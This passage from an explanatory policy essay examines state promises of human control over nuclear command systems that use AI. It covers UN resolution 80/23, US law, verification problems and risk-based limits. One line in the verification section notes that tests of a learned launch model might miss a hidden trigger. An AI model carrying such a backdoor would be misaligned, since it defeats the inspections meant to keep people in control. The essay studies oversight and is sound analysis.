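| Pakistan | Endorsed an international blueprint on military AI that calls for "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions (2024) | Political endorsement | Abstained on the UN resolution |
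| Russia | No clear official promise | None | Voted against the UN resolution |
| North Korea | No clear official promise | None | Voted against the UN resolution |
| Israel | No clear official promise | None | Voted against the UN resolution |

Russia's silence matters most because Russia inherited the Perimeter system. Su and colleagues cite Western studies that found broad agreement among Russian experts on keeping humans central to nuclear decisions. This agreement is encouraging, but the experts can't commit their government to it.

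The American law is weaker than it sounds. Section 1638, U.S. Congress' *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, begins with a nonbinding opinion. It then declares a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The section doesn't define those actions, require any reports or set a penalty.

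Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures human control of the final authorisation. The section can't ensure that, because it is a policy about what AI "should not" do. Encode also calls it the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command, although the Nuclear Posture Review came two years earlier. Still, a new administration can replace a posture review by itself, but it would need an act of Congress to repeal a law.

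### The UN resolution

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, with or without AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell relevant forums voluntarily how they are carrying out those policies.
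3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on its agenda for 2026.

The resolution isn't legally binding, despite the word "demands". Mexico, which proposed it, told delegates that it created no new process or mechanism and needed no budget (United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025)). That may have made it easier to support, but it also means nobody has the job of checking whether states comply. The second paragraph has another gap, because "nuclear-weapon states" in the NPT means only China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States.

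The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. States seem to have objected mainly to the nuclear subject, since a broader resolution on military AI passed in committee by 166 to 5, with five abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

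In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their own promise of human control but complained that the text did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The text's preamble does mention benefits for verifying disarmament, but not for running nuclear forces.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the other objections. Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the subject until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan said the text ignored risks outside command systems and overlooked how much states differ in how they run those systems and what they disclose about them.

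Pakistan's point about disclosure is reasonable, since a country with a small arsenal may rely on secrecy to protect it. Russia's argument would be more convincing if the nuclear-weapon states were holding such discussions regularly. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that they have failed to hold sustained talks on how each would put human control into practice. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

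### What followed in 2026

The next NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it added no agreed commitment on AI to the 2022 joint paper. Even a successful conference would have left out some nuclear-armed states. Pakistan, for example, isn't a party to the treaty and says it isn't bound by the conclusions of the review conferences.

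In July, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome asking governments to act immediately, with help from AI developers and researchers, to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. The same month, a representative of OpenAI was among the speakers at a Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome. The appeal has no legal force, but it brought AI specialists into a debate that had mostly been limited to diplomats and nuclear experts.

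Kimball wanted Trump and Xi to begin talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems at their September summit. The summit produced an AI incident channel and a broader AI dialogue, but no published rules for nuclear command. India made its statement in October, when the UN's disarmament committee returned to the subject.

A binding agreement looks unlikely soon. Parallel UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a weakened text that left open whether future rules would be legally binding. The broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. If these governments won't accept binding rules for drones, they will probably be even less willing to accept them for nuclear command.

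### Which decision?

The promises apply to different parts of the path from sensor to missile. The American-Chinese sentence and India's statement concern only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 concerns human action in carrying out the president's decision. The joint wording of 2022 also covers "informing" the decision, which could include early warning and advice.

If an AI wrongly reported an attack and a president ordered retaliation, that would not break the American-Chinese promise, because a human made the decision. It could break the 2022 promise, depending on whether the AI's report counted as "critical" and how closely a person had checked it. If instead the president gave a valid order and software fired the missiles without a crew, that would seem to conflict with section 1638, but not with the American-Chinese promise.

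Su and colleagues point out that states haven't specified which actions must stay in human hands. States also define NC3 differently. In China, the term refers mainly to software for command-and-control systems, while the American definition also includes infrastructure for warning, planning and managing forces. Two governments could therefore promise human control over NC3 while meaning different equipment.

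The phrase "human in the loop" has no precise definition. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) explains that in practice it has meant people checking the information from command systems, dealing with technical problems and making the launch decision. Some people contrast it with a human "on the loop", who watches a system that can act by itself and steps in if necessary. A promise of "human control" could cover either arrangement.

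Decisions made in advance are even harder to classify. In the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, software would carry out responses that the president had chosen in peacetime, so the president could claim to have made the decision. A clear promise would have to require a person to approve each use of nuclear weapons after the warning arrives.

### How much time and what information?

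None of the promises sets a minimum time for a person to decide. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. In that time, a person could press a button but could hardly check a computer's assessment.

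A government that feared losing its weapons would be reluctant to promise a fixed minimum wait before launching, such as ten minutes. It could instead promise never to adopt a procedure that requires a launch decision before a person has checked the warning. Rivals would still argue about what counts as checking, but that is the right question for them to argue about.

The promises also don't require the person to have information that the AI hasn't processed. An officer who sees only an AI's summary is in the loop but can't tell whether the summary is wrong. The Arms Control Association recommends separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise a launch, with a person carrying information from one to the other. But that person would also need access to the original sensor data.

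Militaries can therefore adopt a lot of AI without breaking their governments' promises. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission for analysing large streams of data. The statement shows how much a promise about only the final decision leaves out, though it doesn't mean that AI can order a launch.

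### A limit on risk instead of a rule about people

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that states agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, for example less than 1 in 10 million per year. Each state could then decide how to meet the limit, with or without AI.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once relied mainly on lists of required safety features. After a major reactor study in 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they relied more on calculations of how likely accidents were. By 1986, they had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

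To estimate the risk, engineers can draw an event tree, which follows an error through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI reports a false attack once a year:

1. Automatic checks miss the error 1 time in 100.
2. If they do, operators also miss it 1 time in 100.
3. If the warning reaches the leader, the leader orders a launch 1 time in 1,000.

Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 10 million per year. If the operators come to trust the AI and miss 1 error in 10, the risk rises to 1 in a million. The risk is ten times higher even though the same people are in the loop, which is a good argument for measuring how well they perform.

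Credible figures are difficult to get. Nobody can observe enough nuclear crises to measure how often a leader would act on a false warning, and the safeguards may share a common cause of failure. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that human and organisational behaviour is hard to quantify, but argue that the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because governments would learn how little a promise of human control guarantees. An event tree could also help a government compare two designs when the final probability is uncertain. It would be much less useful for a treaty, because governments couldn't check the calculations their rivals reported.

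### Why a state can't simply show its software

A promise that no software will launch a missile is much harder to check than a promise about objects that inspectors can count, such as warheads. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit missile bases and check how many warheads a missile carried.

The first problem is secrecy. Launch software could reveal how a state recognises an attack and authenticates orders. An enemy could use that information to deceive the system or block retaliation.

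Even a government willing to risk showing its software to a rival couldn't prove much. The rival wouldn't know whether it was seeing the version in use, or whether operators would replace that version in a crisis. A digital fingerprint could show that two copies matched, but inspectors would need access to the computers in the command centres. They would also have to confirm that there was no other way to send a launch order to the missiles. If the system included a learned model, inspectors couldn't tell how it would behave by reading its code, and their tests might miss a hidden trigger.

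A secret automatic launch system would have little value as a threat, so a state that built one to frighten its enemies would want them to know about it. But if a state hasn't announced a system, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't have one. The Soviet Union didn't announce Perimeter, and a government might build something similar to reassure its own leaders that retaliation would happen.

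### What states could show instead

Several less intrusive measures could give a rival some evidence. The UN resolution calls on states to share information voluntarily, and Kimball calls for regular military reports on AI in nuclear operations and for independent audits.

| Measure | What a rival could learn | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on procedure | Which steps require a person, and who that person is | Whether staff follow the procedure |
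| Regular reports | Which tasks use AI and how that changes over time | Tools that the report leaves out |
| Independent audits | Whether someone with access confirms the report | Systems that the auditors never saw |
| Observed exercises | Whether crews can work without AI and question its warnings | What they would do in a real crisis |
| Test results | How often crews catch an AI's mistakes | Unfavourable results that the state withholds |

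Talks on procedure would be the easiest place to start. India has said publicly that only its Political Council can authorise nuclear use, and the United States has described how commanders select targets and who approves the plans. Governments could also say where these procedures use AI and what a person must check before the next step, without revealing any code.

Audits would be more informative, but rivals would disagree about which auditors were independent. Inspectors from a state's own parliament might satisfy its citizens without convincing an enemy. Foreign inspectors would be more credible abroad but would probably have less access. Rivals could instead agree on the questions and let each country's auditors publish answers in the same format, which would at least make omissions easier to notice.

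An exercise can show that a launch procedure works, but not that it is the only way to launch the missiles. For example, visitors to an American missile launch centre could watch two officers turn their keys and learn nothing about the airborne control centre that can launch the same missiles.

These measures would reduce suspicion only modestly if a dishonest government could stage them. As an invented example, suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has secretly automated its launch decision, and that 90% of honest states and 60% of dishonest ones would allow observers at an exercise. Allowing observers would lower the rival's estimate only to about 7%, while refusing them would raise it to about 31%. Refusal would have less effect if honest states often turned observers away to protect their secrets.

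Test results could be more useful if the two sides agreed on the tests beforehand. Each side might report how well its crews told true warnings from false ones. Publishing the details of failures would help an enemy, so governments might share only the test method and whether their crews met an agreed standard. Sharing these results wouldn't verify human control, but it would give each side a reason to find out whether its own crews were capable of it.

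### Are the promises worth making?

A sceptic can argue that governments give up nothing by making these promises. The AI Frontiers commentary maintains that no leader would hand over the nuclear decision, and if that is right, the promises only rule out something no leader would do. A government with a secret automatic system could also make the same promise as an honest one, so a rival learns little from it.

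The UN vote is some evidence against this view. If such wording had no consequences for nuclear-armed states, they had little reason to oppose a non-binding resolution. Mennesson and Harjani infer that these governments wanted to avoid new expectations about their behaviour. But the governments may also have disliked states without nuclear weapons setting the terms, so the vote doesn't show that they planned to automate anything.

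A promise can also matter inside a government. An officer who objects to an automatic launch mode can cite published policy, and a legislator can ask how a new system complies with it. Section 1638 has this advantage even though it sets no penalty. This works only if someone knows about the system and is willing to object, which is more likely in some countries than in others.

After an accidental launch, a promise of human control would help most with assigning responsibility. If the launching government had promised to keep control, the target country could demand compensation without first establishing whether an AI, a faulty circuit or a saboteur had caused the launch. If the missile came from Russia, North Korea or Israel, the target country could still demand compensation, but it couldn't point to a clear promise that the launching government had broken.

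A promise of human control would do less to support a denial. A government could cite its published procedures as evidence that it hadn't intended the launch, but so could a deliberate attacker. Earlier reports and audits would make the denial somewhat more believable, especially if the government had admitted problems in them before it had a launch to excuse.

The promises listed above also don't require states to notify anyone, unlike the 1971 Accidents Agreement, which requires the United States and Russia to do so. Other states could add a sentence promising to report any nuclear launch they didn't order, even before they know the cause.

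Saltini and Pan warn that promises of human control can create an illusion of safety. That danger is greatest when a promise covers only the final decision, because it forbids something few leaders seem to want but still lets militaries automate the information leaders rely on. A government could reduce the danger by publishing, with its promise, a list of the steps a person must take and the information that person must see before taking them.
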